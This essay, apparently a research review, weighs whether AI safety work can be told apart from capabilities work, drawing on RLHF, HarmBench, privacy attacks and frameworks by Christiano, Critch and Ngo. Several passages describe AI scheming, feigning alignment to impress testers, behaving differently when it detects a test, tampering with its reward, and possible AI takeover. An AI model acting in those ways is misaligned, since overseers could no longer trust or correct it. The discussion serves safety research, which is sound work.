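In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied a weakness of RLHF, a training method that usually treats all human raters as equally reliable. They simulated four raters who each judged well in one area and poorly outside it. When they sent each comparison to the rater who knew most about it instead of to a random one, the average final score on a simulated walking task rose from 259 to 890. With real people, nobody would know in advance who the best rater was, so the experiment shows how much RLHF loses by ignoring expertise but not how to fix the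 problem.

The researchers answered all six questions in prose, including the four designed as checkboxes. Under question 9 they wrote that they hoped "to increase the capabilities of RLHF". They reasoned that AI will get better at goals that are easy to specify, such as clicks or profit, whatever safety researchers do, and that better human feedback could help AI keep up on tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research itself. They called this outcome uncertain and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the counterargument. Under question 10 they wrote that better RLHF could speed up the most advanced systems and let people with less expertise train AI for antisocial purposes.

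Daniels-Koch and Freedman were unusually frank in their answer to question 15. They expected this kind of research to reduce existential risk on balance but weren't sure. They also thought the details of their own paper were unlikely to outweigh anyone's strong views about the whole field, and they are probably right. Someone who believes that RLHF mainly intensified the race between AI companies will disapprove of a paper that could make RLHF work better, however carefully its authors fill in the form.

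Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had less of a tradeoff to justify in *HarmBench*, a standard test of how easily attackers can get language models to do harmful things. The test covers 510 harmful behaviours, and they used it to compare 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. A few of the behaviours invade privacy, such as stating a person's religious beliefs based on a picture of them.

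Because the test covers only harmful tasks, Mazeika and colleagues expected it to lead to tools that improve defences more than general capabilities. But they also wrote that automated attack tools could make AI more reliable, for instance if developers used them to look for failures on ordinary tasks. That would give companies a stronger economic incentive to deploy AI in more autonomous settings. They judged that the help against misuse currently outweighs this risk. They also reported a measurement, which is rare in these sheets. Their new defence did not significantly lower a model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots answer.

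Another team, which developed ways to read and adjust a language model's internal states, argued that its work had not broadly improved general capabilities because the underlying model stays the same. In answer to question 10, the team said people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder as a result. In this sheet, as in those for Neural Cleanse and *HarmBench*, the feared side effect comes from how people respond to safer AI, and it could happen without models becoming more intelligent. The boxes in questions 11 to 14 don't cover that sort of effect.

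Researchers who test language models for contradictory answers took a more drastic approach to question 9, writing that they had removed all ideas about AI capabilities from their paper. This is a sensible precaution that more researchers could take, but their answer doesn't address how the paper improves safety. Outsiders also can't check how thorough the removal was without seeing what the team took out.

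Ticks can be hard to interpret. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) argue that people need to settle which values AI should follow at the individual, organisational, national and global levels. The paper has no experiments, and it is hard to see what capability it could advance, but question 14 has a tick. Perhaps they took "the study of AI" literally. The tick may also be an oversight, since Hendrycks and Mazeika's template for authors comes with every box ticked.

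### Two sheets for privacy research

None of these papers is mainly about privacy. Researchers who publish privacy attacks often assess their own work in a statement on broader impact. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors state on a checklist whether they have discussed the good and bad effects their work could have on society. The checklist includes surveillance as an example of a bad effect.

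In *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024), the researchers concede that work on privacy attacks, including their own, can increase the risk to deployed models in the short run, but they believe that exposing the risk is an essential step towards reducing it. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) weighs the benefit of tighter audits of differential privacy against the chance that someone will use the same attacks on undefended models. The researchers argue that their focus on auditing systems with formal guarantees limits the danger, but that focus doesn't prevent anyone else from using the attacks on other systems.

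The two example sheets below are for imaginary papers. In one paper, a team finds a way to tell, with less computation, whether a record was in a language model's training data. In the other, a team removes repeated passages from the training data so that the model memorises fewer of them. In this example, removing them also shortens training without making the model less accurate.

| Question | Cheaper membership inference | Removing duplicates |
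|---|---|---|
| 9. Safety more than capabilities | Developers can test for leaks before release, and the model itself gets no smarter | The model gives away less of its training data, which the authors must argue is worth more than the cheaper training |
| 10. Red teaming | Developers could find out whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and so measure their progress better | Developers could spend the savings on a larger model |
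| 11. General tasks | No tick | Tick, because preparing training data is ordinary capabilities work |
| 12. General goals | No tick, unless the speedup is useful for other tasks | Tick, for efficiency |
| 13. General aptitude | No tick | No tick |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | No tick, if "the study of AI" is set aside | Tick, because the same step improves privacy and efficiency |

The defence gets three ticks and the attack gets none. This is strange if the aim is to protect people, since a patient whose medical record is in the training data has more to gain from the defence. But questions 9 to 14 are about general capabilities and existential risk, and an attacker who finds out that her record was in a clinic's training data does her real harm without affecting either. The attack paper's author could follow every instruction without mentioning her. A good broader impact statement would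 include her, so it is the more useful of the two documents for privacy research.

There is an argument for removing some of the defence paper's ticks. Developers already have a financial reason to remove duplicates, so the paper may hardly change how capable models become. Hendrycks and Mazeika made the same argument about their faster version of GPT-2. But if developers would have removed the duplicates without the paper, they would also have got the privacy benefit without it.

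Question 13 would be difficult for the deanonymisation study by Lermen and colleagues. Identifying who wrote a set of anonymous posts takes careful reading, searching and inference, and general cognitive ability may well predict skill at it. A tick would then mean that models are likely to get better at unmasking people as their general capabilities rise. That is a good reason to warn people about the attack, so the tick shouldn't count against the study.

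### Problems with grading one's own work

In every sheet described above, except the two imaginary ones, the authors judge their own paper favourably. This doesn't prove bias, since researchers who conclude that their work is harmful may decide not to publish it, and those who fill in a voluntary questionnaire about existential risk probably chose their projects with that risk in mind. But if the answer is always favourable, the sheet does little to help readers tell good projects from bad ones.

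There is also no threshold for failing. Although Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure their effects on safety and capabilities, none of questions 9 to 14 requires a number. Counting ticks would be a poor substitute for measurement because the questions overlap. In the example of removing duplicates, all three ticks come from one side effect, cheaper training.

Authors also differ in how much related work they include. The improvements that other researchers got from adversarial training weren't counted against the original paper, whereas Daniels-Koch and Freedman considered what RLHF as a whole might lead to. The guidance for question 9 allows authors to discuss "this work or line of work". Almost any side effect looks small when authors judge only their own paper. Considering the whole line of work gives a better idea of what is at stake, but it leads to nearly the same answer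 for every paper in a field.

Later effects are the hardest to judge because authors fill in the sheet when they publish, before anyone has used their results. Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote theirs in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they could hardly have known how much money would soon depend on RLHF. It would help if someone outside the team filled in a second sheet without seeing the first, and if the authors returned to their answers a few years later. A large disagreement between two sheets would show readers which answers depended mostly on the authors' judgement, though neither step would make later effects predictable.

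The sheet is more useful for getting authors to disclose things. A reader of the Jiminy Cricket paper might never have thought about the change to the software library if question 10 hadn't prompted the team to mention it. Readers can then disagree with the authors about how much it matters.

### A survey of alignment researchers

Individual sheets show how a few teams reasoned, but not how common their attitudes are. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) published the results that May in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers both that survey and another of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

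The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities, and that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. But they predicted that their colleagues would see safety and capabilities work as incompatible.

The answers count against an absolute ban, but they don't show how large a side effect the researchers would tolerate. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so even a fairly strict person could reject the first statement. Someone who accepts only projects that help safety more than capabilities would reject it, and so would someone who thinks that making AI more capable is the best way to make it safe.

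The respondents were also volunteers. *survey for alignment researchers*, apparently the invitation to take part, offered a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation for each completed form. If researchers with stricter views were less likely to reply, the respondents' beliefs about their colleagues may have been accurate overall, even though they didn't match the answers the survey collected.

The results are also more than two years old. The respondents generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, and anyone who now expects it sooner may be less relaxed about research that could bring it closer.

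## The view that making AI more capable is part of making it safe

Some researchers accept capability gains because they think those gains help protect people. They may think that a more competent system makes fewer harmful mistakes, or that some dangers appear only in more capable models. They may also expect companies to adopt safety methods that improve the product, or hope that AI will eventually do safety research itself. People often switch between these arguments, although they justify different things. For example, someone can agree that customers want safer products and still see no reason to build the next model sooner.

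### Fewer harmful mistakes

Incompetence can do a lot of harm. If a hospital's AI assistant confuses two patients with the same name, it may send one the other's test results. A model that reads more carefully would notice the different dates of birth. Competence also helps with mistakes that nobody thought to test for, whereas a filter catches only the kinds of failure its designer had in mind. The same reasoning applies to much larger harms, since an AI adviser that understands a military crisis well is less likely to start a war by accident.

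The argument doesn't work for harm that somebody intends. An assistant that can compare dates of birth can also compare an anonymous case report with the local news and identify the patient. The argument also fails if the AI itself has bad aims. The system's safety when it becomes able to do serious damage is then what matters, and reaching that point sooner doesn't help.

### Studying dangerous behaviour in models that can show it

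Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems. It argued that this research requires an institution that can work with large models and also prioritizes safety. The same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that talking about safety and capabilities separately was a false dichotomy.

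This view has some merit, because a method for catching deception can't be tested on a model too weak to deceive anyone. If Lermen and colleagues had run their deanonymisation study on a model that couldn't search the web or compare writing from different sites, they might have wrongly concluded that pseudonyms were safe. Researchers with access to a model before its release can also find problems while there is still time to fix them.

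Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, found that it is hard to predict which safety methods need capable models. He was interested in debate, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and in decomposition, which breaks a hard question into easier ones. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he had expected these methods to start working with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. His experience supports the view that some safety research has to wait for capable models, but it doesn't show that safety researchers should hurry to build them. He found it a fairly compelling criticism that he could have worked on methods suited to smaller models while others built the larger ones.

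Researchers can also produce dangerous behaviour on purpose, for instance by training an agent that behaves well until it can tamper with its own reward. One commenter on the same post objected that the most informative example would get its abilities the same way as a future dangerous system, so creating it would advance capabilities. This worry is fair for training new and stronger agents, but less so for experiments on a model a company has already built.

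Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can study strong models while others build them. This doesn't fully answer Anthropic's argument, which is partly about who should build them. If powerful models are coming anyway, it's better for some of the companies building them to look for dangers early. But this only helps if those companies act on what they find, even when that's expensive.

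By September 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on restraint. This is compatible with what Altman wrote in 2023, but OpenAI was conceding that capabilities can get too far ahead of what researchers have learned about controlling them. Much published safety research gets its main results without a frontier model.

### Safety methods that improve the product

An alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. When the tax is negative, the safer system is also the better product, so a company would want it even if nobody there cared about safety.

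A safety method protects people only if developers use it, and careless developers are the least likely to pay extra for one. If the method makes their product more attractive, they may adopt it even if they remain careless and no law requires it. A researcher choosing between two equally protective methods would therefore have good reason to develop the one that also improves the product, even though it does more to advance AI capabilities.

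But a safety researcher may add little by working on a method that companies want anyway. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to put a lot of effort into making AI follow instructions on fairly short tasks with results that people can check. They think the companies will probably succeed, because customers notice when an AI does such tasks badly.

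Customers wouldn't notice scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that a schemer waiting for its chance looks as good as an honest AI, and perhaps better, because it is trying to impress whoever tests it. Companies therefore have little short-term commercial reason to find a robust solution. Their commercial incentive is to fix failures that customers can see, and those don't include some of the failures that worry safety researchers most.

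### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also improved a product. It is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a rule for it. For example, most people can tell a polite refusal from a rude one but would struggle to define the difference precisely enough for a computer.

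Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and often train it further on good answers written by people. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the scores are related to the raters' choices by this formula:

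Probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. It gives about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The developers then use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. They usually subtract a penalty as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour:

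Objective = average score − β × distance from the earlier model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the language model may learn to give strange answers that the reward model scores far too highly because no rater saw anything like them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to name the person behind an anonymous account. If raters prefer a polite refusal to an answer that gives a name, training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to refuse. The same raters will also prefer clear explanations and working code, so this training makes the chatbot more useful too. Developers can choose which requests the raters see, but the method teaches refusal and usefulness equally well.

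### Why Christiano thought it was safety work

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which Christiano published in January 2023, defends his decision to work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He reasoned that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to take the actions they rate highest. RLHF is a basic version of this method.

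Christiano didn't expect basic RLHF to be enough, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well until it can cause trouble too quickly for anyone to correct it. He thought getting RLHF to work would let researchers move on to these harder problems. He also rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, so his defence doesn't cover all work that makes a chatbot score better with raters.

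Some of Christiano's readers thought RLHF made models more dangerous. One argued in the comments that a model trained only to imitate text stays fairly close to what people would write, while RLHF pulls it away from that. Christiano answered that almost all of the differences his critics had pointed out came from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier training on good examples, not from reinforcement learning. But he shared a related worry, that an AI selected for actions that earn a high reward might disempower humanity to get it, and RLHF, though meant to teach a model what people want, could produce such an AI.

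### What it did for commercial chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Christiano and his main critic in the comments disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to that success.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on examples, including answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the difference in quality between them was real but modest, and that training on good dialogues would have worked about as well for ChatGPT. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better from the day it came out. OpenAI may also have trained text-davinci-003 on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference between the two models. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, which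 may have mattered more to the public than how OpenAI trained it.

The critic's better evidence came from Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney became notorious for hostile replies, and the critic called it "economically unviable". He argued that RLHF had given OpenAI finer control over its chatbot, including over whether it made controversial remarks, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. This evidence depends on somebody else's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF on Sydney. Still, a company with a reputation to protect cares about how its chatbot behaves when users provoke it, and a small difference on ordinary test questions is weak evidence about that behavior.

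If the critic is right, RLHF had a negative alignment tax, and that is what he objects to. A chatbot that insults fewer people is safer in an everyday sense, but a large company can also risk releasing it. He thought the release had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano's defence relies heavily on the claim that RLHF would have arrived soon anyway. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have avoided the method if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercial AI. The critic added that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed largely the same people.

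*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a more general objection. Markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and the post doubts that machine learning was that competitive. If it wasn't, an idea could go unused for years, even if it looks obvious once somebody has made it work.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most of science consists of doing things sooner or differently, and that this matters a lot. He also said that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the good ones. Both replies are reasonable, but if having RLHF a year early gave alignment researchers a useful head start, it probably gave chatbot companies one too.

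The dispute is partly about how much safety research speeds up AI progress. Christiano expected it to cause only a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed progress up. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Neither figure isolates the effect of RLHF, since releasing ChatGPT was a separate decision.

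Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, a gap between what models could do and what people had so far got them to do. Such a gap can close suddenly, leaving less time to adjust. A reader replied that it would be better if people then collectively decided not to rush forward. That would be better, but one researcher deciding whether to publish can't make it happen. I give Christiano's argument more weight where the gap is about to close anyway.

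### AI that can do safety research

The most ambitious argument is about AI systems that could take over safety research from people. Greenblatt and Stastny discuss "deferring" to AI, which means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. They think it would be safest to defer to systems that are only slightly more capable than they need to be, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to supervise.

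Such systems would need to be good at the confusing conceptual questions that make up much of safety research. Experts disagree about these questions, and nobody can check the answers quickly. Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that companies will prioritize these skills, since customers mostly pay for work they can check. They therefore want AI to be able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when more dangerous abilities arrive. They would like to avoid speeding up the dangerous abilities too, but admit that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable".

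How much acceleration there is makes a large difference, as these invented dates show:

| | AI can take over safety research | AI becomes dangerous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | Month 36 | Month 30 | Help comes 6 months late |
| Project with a small side effect | Month 26 | Month 28 | Help comes 2 months early |
| Project with a large side effect | Month 24 | Month 20 | Help comes 4 months late |

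If the side effect is small, the project makes help arrive before AI becomes dangerous, but everyone loses two months. If the side effect is large, the gap is shorter but AI still becomes dangerous before help arrives, and everyone working on other plans loses ten months.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai (2026) proposes improving AI systems' strategic judgement. He hopes that systems with good judgement of this kind would recognise the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and would help people arrange a pause. He prefers this to having AI systems refuse to do capabilities research, because companies could train the refusals away. He also thinks strategy may be easier to teach than philosophy, because the target is clearer.

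Dai warns that making AI systems better at strategy could backfire if they aren't aligned, because it would help them take over. One commenter added that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea and lack only the power to coordinate the world. Good advice from an AI might not give them that power, though an adviser that rival governments both trusted could perhaps help.

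### Objections to bringing these skills forward

Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can speed up safety research without speeding up AI research in general. Current models reason poorly about messy questions and are unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. Those weaknesses hold back alignment research, but they also hold back decisions about which experiments would lead to better models. Greenblatt and Stastny partly accept this objection. They advise against most work on making AI more useful in general, which would "clearly accelerate AI progress", and prefer work on narrower skills such as philosophy.

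But training a model in one narrow skill may improve others. Training on logic puzzles, for example, can also improve a model's mathematics. Asking models to think step by step helped lead to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though it once looked like a harmless way to get better answers. A method for improving philosophical reasoning might similarly help models plan AI experiments, and a rival might need only a vague description to copy it.

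Greenblatt and Stastny's methods make this objection harder to dismiss. They suggest training a model on tasks that are easier to score, such as forecasting, and looking for those that also improve its conceptual research. They expect training to transfer substantially between tasks by then. If training on forecasting can improve a model's conceptual research, it could well improve its capabilities research too.

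Faster progress also leaves less time for campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method or working out how to verify the use of computer chips. AI might help people do this work faster, but a company opposed to a pause would probably have better models for lobbying against one. Greenblatt and Stastny agree that more time would be "highly preferable" to deferring to AI systems in a rush. Their plan is mainly for a situation in which nobody has secured that time, and they hope the AI systems could then help create some, for example by helping rivals coordinate. Someone who still expects a pause to succeed has less reason to accept the loss of time.

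The remaining objection is that trustworthiness may be scarcer than skill. Models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them, and even a highly skilled AI alignment researcher would be of limited use if nobody could rely on its conclusions. Ordinary progress may also make models more skilled without making them more trustworthy. On this view, safety researchers should work directly on alignment, for instance by stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. That work can also make models more capable, as RLHF did, but that isn't its aim.

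Greenblatt and Stastny mostly set scheming aside in their post and assume that someone else has dealt with it. They propose tests for other failures of trust. One is to ask an AI to reproduce unpublished research, so that it can't have learned the answers in training. Another is to deliberately weaken human supervision during training and measure how much worse the AI behaves, which gives some idea of how it will behave on tasks that people can't supervise at all. They don't expect such tests to give high assurance.

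They also think that, on the default path, slightly more of the risk comes from AI systems that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. This partly supports the critics, because a careful developer who followed the plan would be left mainly with a problem of trust. The estimate for the default path doesn't settle the matter, since it combines the risk from poor alignment with the risk from poor skill.

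Some supporters reply that a small safety project could hardly speed up an industry that already spends billions on capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same project could easily improve important skills that companies have neglected. Critics face a similar difficulty, because if conceptual reasoning were such a bottleneck for AI research, companies would have a strong reason to improve it themselves, and a safety project would change less. But companies may be slow to work on skills that are hard to measure, in which case the project could greatly affect both safety and capabilities research.

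Experiments could settle part of this. Researchers could train a model to reason better about philosophy, then test whether it also got better at designing machine-learning experiments. A clear case of one skill improving without the other would weaken the critics' argument considerably. If both improved together, the researchers would have good reason to keep the training method private.

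## The view that research should not be sorted into safety and capabilities

People who want safety researchers to avoid capability gains and people who defend those gains both assume that safety research can be told apart from capabilities research. Several writers doubt this for different reasons. Their tests for judging a project also differ, so the same project can pass one and fail another.

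### It depends who uses the research

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. An AI that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build something dangerous. Tools for looking inside a model help developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. An assistant can also give truthful answers to someone working on an unsafe system.

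Critch also thinks that advances in safety and alignment "almost always" shorten the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. If researchers find a better way to make AI do what people want, companies quickly use it to sell products and to build tools for their own programmers. But he thinks an earlier arrival sometimes makes people safer, so he doesn't conclude that the research is bad. His example is that if AGI arrived late, it could abruptly take advantage of all the computer chips that had accumulated by then.

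"Almost always" is a strong claim for an argument without measurements. It is convincing for methods that make a model more obedient, since customers want obedience, but less so for tests that show a model isn't fit to release. Research on such tests could instead do harm by slowing down careful companies. If no law requires the tests, careless companies may skip them and take the lead.

*AI safety is not a model property* makes the related argument that nobody can make a model safe without considering where and how people use it. For example, a model asked to compare two pieces of writing can't tell whether the request comes from a biographer or a stalker. Researchers are in a slightly better position, because they can often find out who is likely to use their work.

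*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes two ways better alignment can backfire. One is the "bad principal" problem, where the person the AI obeys wants to misuse it. The other is a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

A hypothetical example shows how the valley works. Suppose a product would earn its developer $10 million a year and be worth another $5 million to everyone else. Each serious failure costs the developer $1 million and everyone else $5 million. At 20 failures a year, the developer would lose money, so it doesn't release the product. Safety researchers then reduce the failures to five. The developer now makes $5 million and releases the product, but everyone else loses $20 million, so society is $15 million worse off than with no product. At one failure a year,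 society would be $9 million better off than with no product.

A law that made the developer pay the full $6 million for each failure would remove the valley, because the developer wouldn't release the product until failures fell to one a year. Whether the same research does harm or good can therefore depend on the law. *Sociotechnical AI safety* calls the valley a "ditch of danger" and adds that developers at this stage still don't know how the system does its useful work.

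One of Critch's readers objected that an AI that obeys the wrong people is still aligned. If AI that nobody can control is much more dangerous than AI controlled by the wrong people, research on obedience is probably worthwhile even without a forecast of who will use the AI. Another reader estimated that about half of the ways AI could go wrong would remain even if researchers solved alignment. If that is right, ignoring who will use the AI would be reckless.

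### Two meanings of capability

Some of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. An EA Forum post distinguishes between what a system can do and how well people can get what they want by using it. In the second sense, making an AI follow instructions more reliably increases its capability by definition. For example, no one would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby, however well it cleaned, so making it safer would also make it more capable in this sense.

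Safety research can also raise capability in the first sense. A system that learns people's values from examples may need a good understanding of human psychology, which it could use for other things.

Hendrycks and Mazeika define general capabilities in the first sense, so pointing to the robot's new buyers doesn't show that it fails their test. The second sense also depends on whose wants count. If a stalker asks a chatbot to unmask a pseudonymous poster and it refuses, it does what the company that trained it to refuse wants, but not what the stalker wants.

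The same post argues that the value of safety research depends on whether failures come gradually or suddenly. If they come gradually, each improvement prevents some harm. But a system might seem safe until it gains a particular skill, such as recognising when it is in training. Fixing its smaller failures could then lead developers to release it while the worst one remained.

### Effects that are hard to predict

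In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) accepts the distinction between alignment and capabilities for AI systems, but thinks it works badly for research, partly because good research connects subjects in ways nobody planned. For example, physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws that apply to objects on Earth.

His examples from AI include RLHF and scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI whose work they can't easily check. In one experiment, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. A company can use critics like these to catch a misbehaving model, or to produce better training data for a more capable one.

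Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, so even a perfect forecast of what a paper would lead to wouldn't settle their disagreement. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult may regard most current work as useless or harmful, while Christiano defends having worked on RLHF.

Ngo adds that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research but what he calls applications research, which improves performance on a narrow task and is unlikely to help much elsewhere. Excluding applications researchers changes the ratio people use to defend training programmes. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which looks like a large improvement. If 8,000 of those capabilities researchers are excluded because they do applications research,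 the ratio falls only from 2:1 to about 1.7:1.

He doesn't want to abolish the categories, though. He proposes to define them by how researchers work, and gives these examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

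The columns run from improving a model's usual performance to preventing its rarest and worst behaviour. The rows run from making things work, through studying what models do, to understanding what goes on inside them. Capabilities research is work near the top left, such as scaling (training larger models on more data). Alignment research is work near the bottom right, such as agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what it means to have goals and act on them.

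Ngo supports the worst-case criterion with a comparison to cybersecurity. Ideally every programmer would write secure software, but this rarely happens unless security is some team's main job. He prefers to study a model's internal workings because behaviour alone doesn't reveal motives, which is also why scheming is hard to detect.

This definition has the advantage that a funder can use it before a project has had any effects. But he chose the two criteria because he expects work that meets them to be good for alignment, and his own examples give some reason to doubt that. The research that best fits his definition is agent foundations, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on. The institute kept some of its research secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

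A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* agreed with the general direction but preferred to ask whether a method still works when even one failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer also wanted researchers to study people as well as AI, since people are often confused about what they want an AI to do. Neither change would make the classification much less subjective. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, February 2026) still listed "alignment research" among the concepts that Ngo found too vague or confused for clear thinking about AGI.

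### Asking who else would pay

ThomasW (2023), in *ThomasW's Quick takes*, suspects that people arguing over whether a company does "real" alignment research often want to know whether the researchers deserve praise, or whether to advise a friend to join them. He suggests asking whether the work has a chance of reducing existential risk, after allowing for any harmful effect on timelines. He also suggests asking whether outside incentives, such as the market, government and social status in Silicon Valley, already encourage it enough.

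Because of the word "enough", a method can earn a company some money and still pass, if the company would otherwise invest much less in it than the danger warrants. ThomasW also doesn't count altruistic funding as an outside incentive, so altruists don't have to abandon a good project just because other altruists support it.

This test is more useful for funding decisions than an argument over definitions is, because it is about what the money would add. But it is hard to apply, since someone has to estimate how much companies would have done anyway. Christiano and his critics still couldn't agree on that for RLHF years later.

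### One privacy tool under each test

Suppose a team develops a tool that searches a language model for memorised personal data, such as home addresses and medical details. Developers can run the tool before release and remove the data it finds. The tool doesn't make the model better at reasoning.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple idea that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find the idea appealing but point out that it conflicts with some of the ways people in the field talk about safety.

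| Test | Does the tool pass? |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika: does it help safety more than general capabilities? | Yes, if protecting privacy counts as safety |
| Ngo: does it concern the worst case and the model's internal workings? | Only partly if it just searches the model's answers, and it may be applications research. More clearly if it explains how models store personal data |
| ThomasW: could it reduce existential risk, and do incentives fall short? | Probably not, because leaked addresses are not an existential risk |
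| Critch: who will use it, and for what? | Yes if developers remove the data, no if thieves use the tool to find it |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini: does it aim to reduce harm from AI? | Yes, whatever happens afterwards |

The tool does not extend what the model can do, but it may let a hospital use a model that previously leaked too much information, which would be a gain in the EA Forum post's second sense of capability.

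The verdicts also change for different reasons. If the team gives the tool to a data broker instead of a hospital, Critch's verdict changes but Ngo's doesn't. If the team rebuilds the tool to study how the model stores a patient's record, Ngo's verdict becomes more favorable, even if the tool finds the same leaks.

Someone who cares about privacy could replace existential risk in ThomasW's test with harm in general. The tool would then pass if companies had too little reason to prevent leaks. If a government introduced heavy fines for leaks, the tool might stop passing, even though it would protect just as many patients. This change makes sense as advice on where to give money, but it would be a strange reason to say the tool had stopped being safety work.

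### Why others keep the division

Funders have a practical reason to keep the division. They have to write a call for proposals before any of the projects has had effects, and telling applicants to do research that turns out well would give them little guidance. NSF excludes safety gains that come from better standard performance, so applicants at least know what to leave out. Without an agreed division, a company could also safetywash more easily by calling its whole research budget safety work.

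*Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022) imagines oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" who all go to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. The writer thought AI safety already worked like this. If so, the field needed a clearer division.

A critic of the division answered, in another forum discussion, that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to prove their work had no effect on capabilities. He compared this requirement to asking renewable energy researchers to emit no carbon. This is a fair objection to the strict rule, but people can still distinguish safety research from capabilities research, just as they can tell a wind turbine from an oil well even though building the turbine causes some emissions.

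The practical argument is weaker against Ngo, who keeps the categories but moves the boundary between them. It is stronger against Critch, who says he has no simple rule and advises researchers to think through how people will use their ideas. A company could always give an optimistic account of how its ideas will be used. It could also claim that a project lacks other incentives, which outsiders would find harder to check than whether the project involved training a larger model.

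### Whether judging by effects avoids the problem

Judging research by its effects avoids some arguments about definitions, but somebody then has to forecast the effects. Sometimes a rough forecast is enough. Suppose a model has memorised 100 patients' records, and the privacy tool lets its developer remove 90 of them and release the model. If the developer would have released it anyway, the tool protects 90 patients. If the developer would have kept it private, the tool leads to the exposure of ten. With p as the probability of release without the tool:

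Expected change in exposed records = 10 − 100p

The tool reduces the expected number of exposed records if p is above 10%, so there is no need to know whether p is 60% or 80%. The calculation leaves out what thieves might do with the tool and whether its success would encourage hospitals to train models on more patients' records.

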